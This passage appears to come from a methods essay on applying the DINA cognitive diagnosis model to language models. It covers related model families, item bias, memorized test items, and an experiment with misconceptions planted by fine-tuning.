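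The concept labels also contained errors, and people who checked 400 of them found 79.3% correct. Of the example problems in the standards that GPT-4.1 mini labelled, it got 72% right. Using only the checked questions raised the figures in the last column to 81.6% for students and 55.7% for Qwen3 80B, so the gap between them hardly changed.

Prerequisites drawn up for people may not apply to a machine. Cui and colleagues argue that the prerequisites are part of mathematics itself, and that a model that fails 3 + 3 but gets 3 × 3 right has probably memorized the second answer. Their argument is convincing for that example, but school standards also reflect the order teachers find convenient, and a language model doesn't learn in that order. This objection doesn't apply to the third test, which doesn't use the prerequisites, but that test's comparison with students is the least fair of the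 three.

An analyst who assumes that language models learn skills in the same order as people may credit a model with basic skills it lacks. It is safer to allow every combination of skills and test the basic ones directly, though this requires more test items.

### Many models from few families

An analyst needs a sample of examinees to estimate slip rates, guess rates and profile shares. Students in the same class share a teacher, but each learns separately. Thousands of the language models on public leaderboards are variants of a few base models that developers have trained a little further, so they are less independent of each other than students are.

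In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) compared five versions of a small Qwen model. The versions had a typical correlation of about 0.90 across individual questions from MMLU and GSM8K, partly because some questions are hard for every model. For the average of the two benchmark scores, the correlation was only 0.46. The average weights both benchmarks equally, so most of its random variation comes from GSM8K, which has fewer questions and on which the versions differed more. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

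Relatedness therefore has no single value, and in a skill profile it could differ from skill to skill. Yang and Chen also calculated the effect of testing 27 variants privately and publishing the best, as Meta did before releasing Llama 4. The variants raise the chance of a lucky high score as much as 5 to 19 unrelated models would, depending on how closely related they are.

For estimating averages, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction. If n observations come in clusters of size m, with correlation ρ within a cluster, they are worth

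n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent observations. In a constructed example, 2,765 language models come in families of 50. With ρ = 0.1 they are worth 469 unrelated models, and with ρ = 0.5 only 108. In the worst case, a second model adds nothing. Two of the 20 models in *GYROval*, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical sets of answers on every item.

Large model families also distort the estimated share of models with each profile. If a base model that is weak in geometry has 500 descendants, weakness in geometry becomes a common profile, and DINA will be more likely to assign that profile to an unrelated model. An analyst can reduce this distortion by giving each family equal weight or keeping one model from each.

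The analyst should check predictions on whole families of models held back from training. Arda and colleagues held back 200 models from the same collection as the ones they trained on, so many of the 200 may have been closely related to those models. Their short adaptive test might do worse on a model built from scratch.

None of this helps with frontier models, because there are so few of them. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) left out some standard psychometric checks in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* because it is unclear what a proper sample of language models would be. Kelly and colleagues fitted an item response model to 84,864 results, but these came from only 26 combinations of a model and an effort setting. If 13 of 26 examinees have a skill and each answers an item once, an estimated slip rate of 0.1 would have a standard error of about 0.08, even if the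 examinees were unrelated.

The analyst could instead estimate slip and guess rates from thousands of weaker models and use those rates to diagnose a frontier model, but this works only if the items behave the same way for both.

### Items that favour some examinees

In DINA, two examinees with the same mastery profile must have the same chance of getting an item right, whichever group they belong to. Psychometricians call this requirement *measurement invariance*. It means each item needs one slip rate and one guess rate for everyone. An item that unintentionally favours one group shows *differential item functioning* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*). Test developers look for such items by comparing groups of students, such as native and non-native speakers, and then revise or remove the items they find.

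*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody should assume invariance between people and language models. Test developers calibrate human tests on people, and the trait a test measures may not exist in the same form in a machine. Jung and colleagues found signs of this when they gave 17 language models standard tests of sexism, racism and morality. Small changes of wording had little effect, but the models were much less consistent when the answer options appeared in reverse order, which hardly matters to people. The scores also did not match the models' behaviour on related tasks, such as writing reference letters.

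These were tests of attitudes, and a mathematics test may transfer better. Still, an analyst shouldn't use slip rates from Tatsuoka's 536 students to diagnose a language model without checking them first.

Invariance can also fail between one language model and another. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 models' answers to 5,761 BBH questions. They fitted the equation

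log odds of a right answer = model's overall strength + item's easiness − distance between model and item

where the distance is measured on a map that the program draws to fit the answers. Items that the same models find unexpectedly easy or hard end up close together. In one set of 250 yes-or-no puzzles about following directions, the 145 items with the answer "No" formed one cluster and the 105 with the answer "Yes" formed another.

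A model's total score doesn't show whether its accuracy depends on the position of the correct option. Two versions of Mistral 7B got 109 and 113 right on 250 questions about humorous changes to names, but the first did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the second about 35 points better when it was C.

Such habits also break local independence, because a model that tends to answer "No" will tend to get all the "No" items right. Suppose ten puzzles require one skill, all have the answer "No", and have a slip probability of s = 0.1 and a guessing probability of g = 0.5. A model that lacks the skill but always answers "No" gets all ten right. DINA treats the answers as independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives a likelihood ratio of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1, in favour of the model having the skill. If five of the ten answers were "Yes",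 the model would get five right and five wrong, and the ratio would be about 165 to 1 against. Using equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers for each skill is an easy fix.

In a separate experiment with 18 models and four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues found that items grouped more strongly by correct answer when the evaluator scored models by comparing their probabilities for the option letters rather than for the full text of the options.

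For existing benchmarks, they add a term for each model's tendency to do better or worse depending on the kind of correct answer. When they left this term out of the scores, two models whose totals differed by only 14 right answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions. The adjusted ranking may not be fairer, since puzzles with the answer "Yes" may also differ in content from those with the answer "No". But an analyst could add a similar term to DINA and check which skill diagnoses stay the same.

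### Memorized items and shared templates

A language model that saw a test item in training may remember the answer, a problem AI researchers call *data contamination*. Its guess rate on that item is then close to 1, while other models' guess rates stay the same. DINA has only one guess rate per item, so it counts the remembered answer as evidence of skill.

Suppose ten items require one skill, with slip probability s = 0.5 and guessing probability g = 0.15. An AI model lacks the skill but has memorized five of the answers and gets the other five wrong. Under DINA, these responses are 29 times as likely if the model has the skill as if it lacks it. Adding items from the same source may strengthen the wrong conclusion, because a benchmark posted online can leak as a whole.

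Memory can also cause wrong answers. In about 8% of the wrong answers to *Humanity's First Exam*, the models solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. DINA would count these as slips or as signs of a missing skill.

The best protection against memorization is to write new items and keep them private. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. For older benchmarks, an analyst can change the numbers or names in each item and compare the success rates. Only a large drop suggests that the model remembered the originals, because even on Kelly and colleagues' newly written questions, the top 12 models' consistency on originals and variants differed by up to 4.5 percentage points.

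A model that misreads one item may misread every variant built from the same template, and DINA would count this as several independent failures. The correction for clustered data applies here too, with templates in place of model families. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation between versions of the same question was 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models, so four versions gave about as much information as 2.5 to 3.1 unrelated questions. The low correlation makes variants useful as separate items, but it also kept us from attributing most of the failures to a missing skill. Where the correlation is higher, analysts can add a term for each examinee's performance on each template.

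### Testing the diagnosis on a known deficit

Each repair needs a check that the resulting diagnosis is right. This is very difficult for students because nobody can directly observe which skills a student has. Researchers therefore mostly check whether the diagnosis predicts the student's answers, as *Beyond ID Embeddings* (2026) acknowledges about its own evaluation. With language models, researchers can do better by creating a model that lacks a particular skill.

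One way to test which abilities a benchmark depends on is to disable parts of the model. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) defined ten abilities, such as deductive and spatial reasoning, and used an AI model to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For each ability, they identified the 1.024% of parameters in one type of layer that mattered most and set them to zero. They then measured how much of its above-chance accuracy the model lost on ten benchmarks. For example, if accuracy falls from 70% to 55% and guessing would give 25%, the model has lost 15 of its 45 above-chance points, or a third.

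Zeroing a model's parameters creates deficits that are only roughly known. For Llama 3.1 8B, scores on GSM8K's word problems depended most on recalling knowledge and understanding relationships in the text, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. This could be a real feature of GSM8K, or the zeroed parameters may have served more than one ability. Kim and colleagues used the damaged models to study the benchmarks, not to test a cognitive diagnosis model.

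Training a misconception into a model produces a more precise deficit. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, using 20 algebra misconceptions and three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In one misconception, a student multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 1) = 15 becomes 6x + 1 = 15. The researchers first trained the models to solve 16 types of equation correctly, then trained them on worked solutions containing the mistake.

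The models learned the misconception but also began to make mistakes on equations where it didn't apply. Adding correct examples, sometimes as few as one for every four faulty ones, largely solved this. The models then made the intended mistake on 90% to 95% of the relevant problems and mostly solved the others correctly. When trained on wrong final answers without the steps, they reproduced the misconception less than 30% of the time, even with up to 1,600 examples.

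Nobody appears to have tested whether a cognitive diagnosis model can find a deficit planted this way. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, the unlearning study, comes closest, but unlearning may leave some of the knowledge in place, so the true mastery profile is uncertain.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. A researcher could choose eight algebra skills and make copies of several base models, then train most of the copies to have a misconception that disables one or two skills and leave the other copies intact. The researcher would give each copy a long test to confirm which deficits had taken hold and check whether they had spread to other skills. A second researcher, who doesn't know which copy has which deficit, would then fit DINA to the copies' answers on a shorter test, using a Q-matrix written in advance.

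The shorter test might still need to be fairly long. The table shows the expected errors, assuming each item requires only one skill and we start with even odds that a copy has that skill.

| Slip and guess rates | Items per skill | Missing skills that DINA overlooks | Intact skills that DINA reports missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.5 and 0.15 | 5 | 16% | 19% |
| 0.5 and 0.15 | 20 | 2% | 6% |

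On single-skill items like these, with equal slip and guess rates, counting the right answers for each skill could work just as well as DINA. The experiment should therefore include items that need several skills, where DINA might do better.

Researchers could also estimate the slip and guess rates on copies of one base model and use them to diagnose copies of another, which would test measurement invariance. They could repeat the diagnosis with reworded items to check whether the result changes. Finding planted weaknesses wouldn't guarantee that DINA can find natural ones, which are probably less clear-cut. Failure would be more informative, because a method that can't find planted weaknesses is unlikely to find natural ones.
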